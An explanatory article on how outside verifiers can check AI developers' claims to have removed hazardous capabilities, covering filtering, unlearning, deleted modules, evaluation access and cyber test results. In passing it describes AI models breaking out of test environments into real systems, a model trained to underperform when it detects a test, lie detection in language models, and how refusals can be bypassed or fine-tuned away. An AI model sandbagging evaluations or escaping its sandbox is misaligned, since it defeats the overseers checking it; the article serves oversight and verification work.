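# Checking from outside whether an AI developer has removed a model's hazardous capabilities

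## What developers say they have removed, and how

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes say that a model lacks a hazardous capability, such as skill in making biological weapons or breaking into computers, because of something they did to the data, the training or the finished model. Such a statement is a *removal claim*. For example, in August 2025 OpenAI published two language models, called gpt-oss, for anyone to download, and wrote that it had filtered their training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

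The *verifier* is the outside party that checks such a claim. It may be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 on practice networks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It may also be a private evaluator such as SecureBio, whose *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives an OpenAI model's scores on biology so specialised that only a handful of people know it, or a regulator applying a law such as the European Union's AI Act.

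The verifier's answer matters because developers use claims about missing capabilities to justify decisions. Anthropic described its model Sonnet 5 as not optimised for cyber tasks and much weaker at them than its strongest model, Mythos 5. It therefore gave Sonnet 5 safeguards like those on two other models well below Mythos 5. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* explains that OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data to gpt-oss-safeguard, a later variant of gpt-oss. For that reason, OpenAI applied its earlier worst-case estimates to the new models instead of running new worst-case tests.

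The stakes are highest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it cannot take the copies back or screen how people use them. OpenAI relied on more than its filter when it released gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss model card*, staff also retrained the larger model as an attacker might, and an internal advisory group concluded that the retrained model still fell short of the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber capability.

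### How training puts a capability into a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *pretraining* as the first and most compute-intensive stage, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. In this stage, a language model repeatedly predicts the next *token* (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more likely each time.

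Post-training comes next. It includes *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*.

Two common safeguards, refusal training and classifiers, leave the model's underlying knowledge unchanged, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Someone who finds the right wording can get the model to answer a dangerous request, and someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and run the model without a classifier. *Suppression* means that the model does not show a capability but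 still holds it in its weights. A developer who claims removal is claiming more than suppression, and there are four main ways to attempt removal.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct method is never to train the model on hazardous material. A *pretraining filter* is the set of rules and classifiers that removes documents or passages containing it before the model is first trained.

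*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic built a filter to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data. The team had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones, and compared six kinds of classifier on them. The best was a large model given a written definition of harmful content, but it cost too much to run over the whole collection. A much smaller fine-tuned model performed almost as well, so the team used it to score every document for harmfulness. They then removed every document that scored above a threshold and trained new models from scratch on the rest.

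At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. The effect is real but far short of removal, although the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with.

When Chen and colleagues added the large classifier as a second step, the resulting filter unexpectedly raised hazardous knowledge slightly. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A verifier should be wary of a filter's test score unless the test used documents like those in the training data.

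Other designs save money by first screening documents against a word list. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, an open study of filtering, only documents with two or more blocked terms went on to a classifier.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, however. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried two methods. In *loss masking*, the unwanted tokens remain in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder replaces each unwanted token.

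The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could afford were too small to show dangerous skills. They measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this was about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the filtered model after token removal, and about one-thirtieth after document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the effect of filtering grew with model size.

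With loss masking, an inspector would still find the hazardous passages in the training files, and only the mask would show that the model was not trained to predict them. "Filtering" can also mean making material scarcer without excluding it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by a factor of about two, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

### Leaving specialised training out

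A developer can also leave the pretraining data unchanged and choose not to teach a skill during post-training. This choice matters more now because, as Bengio and colleagues note, gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it deliberately did not train the model on cyber tasks, but that the model's cyber skills improved anyway as it became more capable in general.

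This leaves negative evidence on file, in the form of an inventory of datasets and training tasks with nothing of the relevant kind in it. The evidence is only useful if the inventory is complete, and someone has to decide what counts as relevant. Ordinary programming exercises, for example, teach a good deal that is useful for attacking software.

### Unlearning

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or skills. In the simplest technique, gradient ascent, the developer collects examples of the unwanted material, called the *forget set*, and adjusts the weights to make that text less likely, the reverse of ordinary training. Other methods estimate how much each training example shaped the weights, or change only a small part of the model.

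Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three depths of unlearning. Behavioural suppression stops the model from expressing the knowledge in response to ordinary questions. Representation-level attenuation weakens the internal traces of that knowledge. True forgetting would make the model equivalent to one retrained without the data to be forgotten, which none of the methods they reviewed achieves. They found that gradient ascent moves the weights in a new direction rather than back along the path by which the model learned, and leaves the internal representations largely intact. Rathi and Radford point out that a few steps of hostile fine-tuning defeat current unlearning methods.

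So of the four routes, unlearning is the one most likely to turn out to be suppression under another name.

### Confining knowledge to weights that the developer deletes

The newest approach lets the model learn the material, but only in a part that the developer can cut out. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some of a model's internal units for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as hazardous updated only the reserved weights. The researchers switched those weights off during training on text labelled as safe, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Unlabelled text could update all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

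The method is attractive because it tolerates bad labels, which are a serious problem for filters. Shilov and colleagues cite one hazardous-biology classifier that caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. In their method, text that the labelling missed still tends to update the reserved weights, so deleting those weights also removes much of what the model learned from that text. They tested this by removing biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. Retraining brought the biology back after 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for a standard unlearning method and 85 to 92 million for data filtering. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge.

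In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be switched on or off, so one model has 16 versions. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering its data out of training. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether anyone could use them to do harm. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to any Claude model.

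The modules are meant to let trusted customers keep virology while everyone else goes without, so a developer that adopted them would still hold the full model. Its claim to have "deleted" virology would apply only to the version without that module, and a verifier would have to establish which version the public gets.

### What each route leaves to compare

The four routes leave different evidence, and they differ most in whether a model with the capability still exists to compare with the one without it.

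| Route | Records a developer should be able to produce | Model that still has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Word lists, classifier, threshold, scores or masks, and the discarded text if anyone kept it | None, unless the developer also trained an unfiltered model |
| Leaving out specialised training | Full inventory of post-training data and tasks | None, unless the developer also trained a version with those tasks |
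| Unlearning | Forget set, code and settings, checkpoints from before and after | The checkpoint from just before unlearning |
| Confining and deleting | Labels, the code that steers updates, checkpoint from before deletion | The same model with the reserved weights in place |

When a developer uses unlearning, the verifier can ask the same questions of the checkpoints from before and after the unlearning and attribute any difference in the answers to it. The earlier checkpoint, called the *pre-removal checkpoint*, is valuable evidence, but it is also hazardous, so the developer has a legitimate reason to destroy it.

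A model trained on filtered data has no earlier, unfiltered version to compare it with. If it fails a virology test, the filter may have worked, the model may be weak at biology generally, or the test may be too hard. Distinguishing these explanations requires a *matched baseline*, a model built the same way without the removal step. Chen and colleagues trained their models in pairs for this reason, and kept the number of training examples equal by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. Few developers are likely to do this at full size. Roland and colleagues call the cost of training several versions of a frontier model prohibitive. The realistic substitute is a pair of much smaller models, plus an argument that the result carries over to the full-size model. Filtering tends to have stronger effects in larger models, which supports that argument, but the evidence for this trend stops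 at a few billion weights.

### Which developers report filtering

Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers do at least basic filtering for safety, and Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others. Developers' written statements are often too vague to test. The gpt-oss statement is unusually clear for a language model because it names a subject and identifies the filter as the CBRN filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The training data passage in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a data processing pipeline that reduces personal information but makes no claim about hazardous knowledge. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* refers to "safety filtering" without naming a subject. For Opus 5, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification". The developers of Beam, a model from late 2026, filtered out sexual content and personal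 data and left detection tailored to individual harms for the future, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Developers of biological models, which work on genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, have been more specific about what they removed. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open's leaves out a large set of viral proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). An inspector could check those exclusions against a catalogue of known viruses, but no equivalent catalogue exists for "harmful content" on the web.

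Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, says the companies disclose little because of competition and worries about copyright. She told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that they could certainly filter their training data, "and who knows if they do it."

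## Turning a removal claim into statements that can be checked

Biderman doubts whether companies filter at all. A verifier who settled that question would still know little about the model, because a public statement about removal usually makes several claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

A fictional developer, Tarn, releases a large language model, Tarn-1, and announces, "We filtered hazardous virology out of the training data, so Tarn-1 cannot help anyone make a biological weapon." Its technical report adds that 10 billion documents remained after filtering and that at most 1 in 100,000 of them is hazardous. Tarn-1 has no matched baseline, meaning a model trained in the same way but without the filter. Tarn did train such a baseline for a small filtered model, and it presents the difference between the two small models as evidence that the filter works.

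The announcement contains or depends on statements about five things: what Tarn did (process), what the data contains (data), what the model can do (capability), how hard the capability is to restore (durability), and whether the evidence concerns the model people use (identity).

| Statement | Checkable version for Tarn-1 | What would refute it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Tarn ran the filter over every document before pretraining and added no hazardous virology later | A batch that skipped the filter, or a later dataset with such material in it | Tarn, in its code, logs and dataset inventory |
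| Data | At most 100,000 of the 10 billion documents meet an agreed definition of "hazardous" | A sound estimate above that number | Tarn, which alone knows what it kept |
| Capability | With an agreed amount of effort, testers cannot get Tarn-1 past an agreed mark on virology tasks | A repeatable result above the mark | Anyone with enough access to the model |
| Durability | Retraining Tarn-1 to reach that mark takes at least an agreed amount of text and computation | A cheaper retraining run that succeeds | Anyone who has the weights or permission to fine-tune them |
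| Identity | The records, the data and the test results all belong to the weights behind the public product | A mismatch at any of those points | Tarn, unless it publishes the weights |

If the filter runs exactly as Tarn describes but still lets too much through, the process statement is true and the data statement is false. The data statement also needs a definition of "hazardous" that two virologists would apply in the same way. For example, the definition should settle whether a textbook chapter on how viruses enter cells counts. The limit of one in 100,000 is a tiny fraction, but here it allows 100,000 hazardous documents.

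Whether that many documents could teach the model anything dangerous is a question about capability. Even perfectly clean data would not settle it, since a model may work out part of the hazardous material from ordinary biology. Outsiders can test the capability statement without seeing Tarn's records. They can refute it with one repeatable success, but they can't prove it by failing, even a hundred times, because testers with other tools or more time might succeed. The checkable version therefore has to specify who tests the model, with what tools and for how long.

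A model can pass every such test and still regain the capability after a little more training. Shilov and colleagues found that the amount of training needed depends heavily on the removal method. A verifier can measure it with a *relearning test*, by training the model further on the removed subject and recording how quickly the capability returns. Resistance to relearning matters most when a developer publishes the weights.

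Identity is the easiest of the five to overlook. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different safeguards, so a statement about "the model" could refer to either product. One product name can also cover several checkpoints. Results in the system card for Claude Opus 5 come from the final version with safeguards on, unless Anthropic says otherwise. But Anthropic ran the cyber capability tests with safeguards off and the jailbreak tests on an earlier version, and the UK AI Security Institute received early checkpoints. There are good reasons for these differences, but a verifier has to record which version each result belongs to. Tarn's two small models raise the same problem more plainly, since neither is Tarn-1.

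### Anthropic's claims about cyber skills

Three real claims show how much depends on which of the five statements a developer has made.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that the model's cyber capabilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The announcement gives neither the method nor the size of any effect. Read strictly, the quoted statement is true if Anthropic made any attempt at all, whether or not it worked. Bathgate inferred more in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, a news report for ITPro. He concluded that the company appeared to have actively toned down the model's cyber skills, though he also wanted to see the safeguards tested.

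To turn the sentence into a capability statement, a verifier would start with the word "differentially", which implies that cyber skills fell while other skills did not, or fell by less. Checking this requires scores on cyber tasks and ordinary programming for both Opus 4.7 and a matched baseline, meaning a version trained without the efforts to reduce cyber skills. Anthropic would have this baseline if it exists. Mythos Preview cannot replace it because it is a stronger model overall.

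The claim about Opus 4.8 is more definite. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of Opus 5 that it had left cyber tasks out of both models' training. But it made this statement two months after publishing Opus 4.8's system card in May 2026, and neither the card's passage on training data nor its chapter on cyber skills mentions leaving those tasks out.

With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests. On one test, it reproduced 78.8% of known software flaws from a short description, compared with 73.1% for Opus 4.7. On a test of writing *exploits* (working code that uses a flaw to take control of a program) for the Firefox browser, it succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 1.2%. The two models were about equal on a third test. With safeguards on, both scored zero on the Firefox test, so a verifier who tried only the public version would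 have found no sign of this skill in either model.

Anthropic published enough scores for Opus 5 to separate finding flaws from exploiting them. The clearest evidence comes from the company's OSS-Fuzz test, which uses about 830 entry points (places where a tester can feed in arbitrary input) in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw with no hint about where one might be, then turn it into an exploit, and the score rises with each stage it reaches.

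The other tests start at a later stage. In the Firefox test, the model is given crashes that an earlier Claude model found and has five attempts at each of 50 crash categories. ExploitBench provides 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patches that fix them. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, requires the model to carry out whole multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. All the scores below were measured with safeguards off.

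| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts ending in a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

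Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz scores support both claims. The Firefox scores support only the claim about exploiting flaws, because the model did not have to find those crashes itself. The system card nevertheless cites the Firefox scores for both claims.

The comparison with Opus 4.8 matters more for a removal claim. Anthropic makes the same process statement about both models, yet within two months the share of Firefox attempts that produced a working exploit rose from 8.8% to 52.4%, and complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. The process statement may be entirely true, but it is compatible with very different levels of capability. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also did not optimise for cyber tasks, produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench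 challenges. The pattern is not limited to Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute concluded after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that attack skills increasingly emerge from general gains in programming and autonomy.

Outsiders cannot confirm that leaving cyber tasks out of training held Opus 5 back, because they have no version of Opus 5 that was trained on them, and it differs from Mythos 5 in other ways too. The explanation is plausible, since the gap between the two models is widest in exploitation, the more specialised skill. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic describes this gap as deliberate, and thezvi's commentary *Claude Opus 5* also attributes part of the model's weakness in cyber offence to the training it did not get. The gap may also be little more than a delay. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that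 the next model, Opus 5.5, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. Either general progress closed the gap or the training changed, and a verifier could not determine which from a finding about Opus 5.

The process statement needs to be more precise before anyone can check it. "Cyber tasks" might mean only exercises in breaking into systems, or it might include finding bugs in source code. The Opus 5 system card adds the word "deliberately", so the statement would still be true if some cyber tasks had been included by accident. This could have happened through training data generated by other models, which Anthropic lists among its sources. A checkable version would be that the post-training inventory contains no dataset or exercise in which the model has to find, reproduce or exploit a security flaw, since a single such item would refute it.

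### Fixing the pass mark before testing

When several standards are defensible, a verifier who picks one after seeing the scores can also pick the verdict. Suppose the claim is that Opus 5 is less dangerous than Mythos 5 in cyberattacks. Counting the OSS-Fuzz targets where each model found a flaw shows no meaningful difference, but counting complete exploits on the same test shows a large one, 4 against 13. If the standard were instead that Opus 5 cannot build a working exploit at all, the model would fail, because it built one in 131 of 250 attempts on Firefox.

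A standard can drift even when everyone acts in good faith. Between the releases of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic reworded the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons in its policy for severe risks. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, where the harm could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Substituting for an expert seems harder than helping, but the required level of harm is lower. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes its earlier conclusions hold under both versions. That may well be right, but a verifier halfway through a check against the old wording would have had to reassess the model against the new one.

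Tests and their settings also change. Anthropic dropped one cyber benchmark from the Opus 4.8 system card and another from the Opus 5 card because the best models were scoring near the maximum. Retiring a test for that reason is sensible, but it leaves any pass mark tied to the test without a measurement. Opus 4.8 scored 5.45 out of 16 on ExploitBench in its own system card, with three trials per flaw, and 5.56 in the Opus 5 card, with five. That small difference matters only if the pass mark lies between the two scores.

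Tarn and its verifier should therefore agree in writing, before the first test, on the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and time available to the testers, whether safeguards are on, and the score that counts as failure. They should also agree on what happens if the result is too uncertain to call. Otherwise Tarn will be tempted to treat an unclear result as a pass, and the verifier, after months of work, may be tempted to treat it as evidence that the capability remains. They should base the failing score on a judgement about harm, such as how much help to a novice would make the risk unacceptable, because setting it at whatever Tarn-1 scores would make the test pointless.

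### Four developers the verifier may face

The amount of checking needed depends on what might be wrong with the developer's account. Tarn could be right, honestly mistaken, selective or deceptive, and the verifier does not know which at the start.

If Tarn's claim is true, the verifier only needs to read the records and repeat a few of the tests. More work would cost more and expose more of Tarn's secrets without changing the conclusion. But a developer that lied carefully would also pass this limited check.

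If Tarn is honestly mistaken, it believes what it says and its files are genuine, but it has measured something badly or lost track of something. Even capable teams with full access to their own data make such mistakes. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had said that the model trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles. The model had in fact trained on a mixture of the public training and test sets. The mistake mattered little because the published scores came from a separate set of puzzles.

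Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious case. After Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that should have run offline, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It discovered the error because it had to prepare its records for an outsider, which is an argument for outside checks even when nobody suspects the developer of wrongdoing.

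To catch honest mistakes, the verifier only needs to repeat the measurements using its own test questions, reading of the dataset inventory, and judgement of which documents are hazardous. It can accept that the files Tarn hands over are real, because Tarn would also want to find such mistakes.

A selective Tarn reports true results but chooses which ones to show. It might train five pairs of small models and publish only the pair with the largest difference, or test ten checkpoints and report only the weakest. Repeating the measurements does not help if Tarn has picked what the verifier measures. The verifier can prevent this by choosing from lists of every training run, dataset and saved checkpoint, provided it has reason to think the lists are complete. This is less convenient for Tarn and takes the verifier some time, but it also catches a dataset left out in good faith, so nobody has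 to decide whether an omission was deliberate. Having the verifier choose is a reasonable minimum for any check that a release decision depends on.

Existing outside evaluations often fall short of that minimum, usually because they have a different purpose. METR (2026) assessed how far Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research, using five tasks and 10 business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. A verifier working under these terms could not have ruled out selection, because it would have seen only what the interface returned. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used the terms to hide anything.

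If Tarn is deceptive, it could show the verifier a clean corpus that it never used for training, rewrite its logs, or connect the test interface to a weaker model. It could also train Tarn-1 to do badly whenever a prompt looks like a test. Careful sampling does not solve this problem, because the material being sampled may be fake. The verifier needs evidence that Tarn could not have forged, and more of it is available for some of the five statements than for others. If Tarn publishes its weights, the verifier can download them and run capability and relearning tests on the same file as everyone else. The process and data statements are much harder to protect against forgery, because Tarn wrote every relevant record, and the verifier would need some way to show that the released weights were trained on the inspected data. If it has no way to do so, its finding should say that the data statement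 holds provided that the corpus Tarn showed is the one it used.

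## Deciding what access the verifier needs

A verifier cannot ask Tarn for everything. Each request costs staff time, reveals trade secrets or creates another way for something dangerous to leak, and some requests have no bearing on the statement in dispute. These are the main candidates:

| Access | Statements it helps to test | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with safeguards off | Capability | Hazardous answers and ways of getting them |
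| Output probabilities | Capability | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Internal activations | Capability | Design details that would help someone copy or attack the model |
| Fine-tuning | Capability, durability | A copy with the capability restored, if the test succeeds |
| Weights | Capability, durability, identity | The whole model |
| Filter code and thresholds | Process, data | Curation methods and the filter's blind spots |
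| Logs of rejected documents | Process, data | An index of hazardous text |
| Pre-removal checkpoint or matched baseline | Process, capability, durability | A working model with the hazardous capability |
| Staff interviews | Process, identity | Know-how that no document records |
| Time | All five | Staff hours and the release date |
| Computing power | Capability, durability | Little besides the cost |

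Testing should begin with safeguards off, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer. Access to *output probabilities*, the chances the model assigns to each possible next token, then greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. On a four-option question, a model with a little knowledge might pick the right answer 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A verifier who sees only the answers would need roughly 300 attempts to tell the two apart, while one who sees the probabilities can read the 30% directly. Probabilities help less with models that reason at length before answering, since each line of reasoning leads to different probabilities.

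*Internal activations* are the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the answer, and they may show knowledge that never reaches the output. Fine-tuning makes the relearning test possible. The verifier can examine activations and fine-tune the model without holding its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any program on the model but cannot copy its weights. This is nearly as good as having the weights for testing capability and durability, but it is weaker for confirming the model's identity, because the verifier depends on Tarn's machines to load the right model.

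With the filter's code, the verifier can run documents it chooses through the filter and see which ones get past. A written description is a poor substitute. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, acknowledges that documentation describes how systems are meant to work rather than how they work in operation.

The verifier can use the filter's logs to check whether every document Tarn kept went through the filter. Tarn kept 10 billion documents. If it rejected another 500 million, the logs should contain scores for 10.5 billion. A lower count would mean that some of the kept documents were never filtered.

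Interviews take few resources and can reveal things that nobody thought to request, such as the names of people who could add data after the filter had run. The other items are useful only if the verifier has enough time and computing power. EleutherAI needed about 17 hours on two graphics processors for each relearning test of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The same test on a frontier model would take far more computing power, so permission to fine-tune is of little use unless someone also provides the hardware.

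### What outside evaluators get now

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys published evaluation reports and sorts access into three levels. At Level 1, evaluators can query the model, including earlier checkpoints and versions without refusal training, and they learn basic facts such as which topics the developer excluded from the training data. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and fuller descriptions of the developer's own tests. Level 3 adds activations, complete internal test reports, and a detailed account of the training data and how the developer selected it.

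As of January 2026, most evaluators could only query the model, and they had days rather than weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They found no evidence that any frontier developer had let outsiders work with a closed model's activations or had disclosed more about training data than Level 1 requires.

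For a removal claim, the most important gap is the lack of information about training data. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 adds none, so a verifier with Level 2 access could test Tarn-1's capability and durability thoroughly and still have no evidence for the data statement. An estimate of how much hazardous text got past the filter, which Charnock and colleagues list among possible disclosures, would help more than the move to Level 2. Developers' public documents do not supply this information. In 2025, EleutherAI reviewed several that mentioned filtering for harmful content, and none gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged the result.

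Working inside a developer's offices does not guarantee deep access either. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, three researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

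### The developers' case for giving less

The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessors should get only the minimum information they need, and that developers should protect training data and weights in particular. It wants access to depend on the purpose of the assessment. An assessor that repeats a developer's tests needs the model and a record of the methods, while one that runs its own tests may need only a representative version of the model and existing documents. The Forum also expects assessors to show that they can protect confidential information before they receive it.

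This is the view of the companies that would be inspected, but the risks are real. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates them for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The report rates permission to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, as the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder could use it to tamper with the model or remove its safety controls. Permission to read the weights carries a high risk of theft, and access to training data carries a high risk that someone could rebuild the model's capabilities. Access to queries and test results carries the lowest risk overall. The report describes its ratings as indicative, and they cover only closed models.

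The ratings justify caution about only some items on the verifier's list. Weights and bulk training data deserve strong protection. Fine-tuning is less dangerous than its rating suggests if the verifier works on an isolated copy that customers never use and that Tarn deletes afterwards. A competitor would probably learn little about building a better model from the filter's definition of hazardous virology, its thresholds or the share of documents it removed. Trade secrecy is therefore not a good enough reason to withhold these details from a verifier bound by a confidentiality agreement.

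### Whether data or computing power can replace access

If Tarn refuses a request for access, the verifier may be able to compensate with more queries or more computation. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this on three auditing tasks. For each task, they trained a *probe*, a small neural network that does the auditing, and varied its level of access to the model, the number of queries it could use, and its number of weights. They ran every combination 64 times. The lowest level of access gave the probe only the model's final output. Higher levels added the output scores or probabilities, then the internal layers one at a time, starting from the output end.

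The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups on average. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. For this task, data and computation replaced access to the classifier's internals, because the outputs already contained everything the auditor needed.

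The second task is closer to the problem of a deceptive Tarn. The probe had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The test covered 1,500 small classifiers and scored detection on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. A probe with access only to the final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the output scores added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

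The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. Giving the probe access to one internal layer raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of example conversations from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them. A probe with 3,000 conversations and no internal access scored 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 reached with one layer and 100 conversations. For Mistral's model, however, more data could make up for the missing layers. Using larger probes improved scores only a little.

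None of the three tasks concerned capability removal, and access extended to internal layers but not to weights or training data, so any lesson for removal claims is an analogy. Measuring what Tarn-1 can do with safeguards off resembles the first task, because the answers are in the output and more testing improves the estimate. Finding a capability that the model has but does not show is more like the other two, where some access to the model's internals helped more than a large amount of extra data. No number of queries can establish how many hazardous documents Tarn kept.

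The lie detectors also transferred badly to new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. A verifier who builds a detector for hidden virology knowledge on another model should expect a similar drop on Tarn-1. The verifier would do better to calibrate the detector on a close relative of Tarn-1 that is known to have the knowledge.

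### The checkpoint from before removal

Suppose Tarn had unlearned virology instead of filtering it out. The pre-removal checkpoint would then be that close relative, and the verifier could give both models the same tests. If the virology score fell from 70% to 28% while general biology stayed near 75%, the unlearning had a large and specific effect. If general biology also fell to 50%, the unlearning damaged the model broadly. If the virology score was only 30% to begin with, there was little to remove, and the unlearning did not cause the low score afterwards.

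The earlier checkpoint also serves as a positive control, a sample that ought to test positive. If the verifier's testers cannot get hazardous virology out of it either, their failure with the released model shows only that their methods are too weak. In a relearning test, the verifier can measure how much retraining the released model needs to match the earlier checkpoint.

All of this assumes that nothing else changed between the two models. If Tarn continued post-training after the unlearning, a difference in scores could come from either step. The verifier should therefore ask for the checkpoints from immediately before and immediately after the unlearning, as well as the released version.

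However, the earlier checkpoint is what Tarn says it has eliminated. Anyone who stole it would have the capability without any retraining. If Tarn had published the unlearned weights because it had removed the capability, a leak of the checkpoint would make that removal pointless. Hurel and colleagues describe a similar leak, in which Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023 and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the public file-sharing network BitTorrent.

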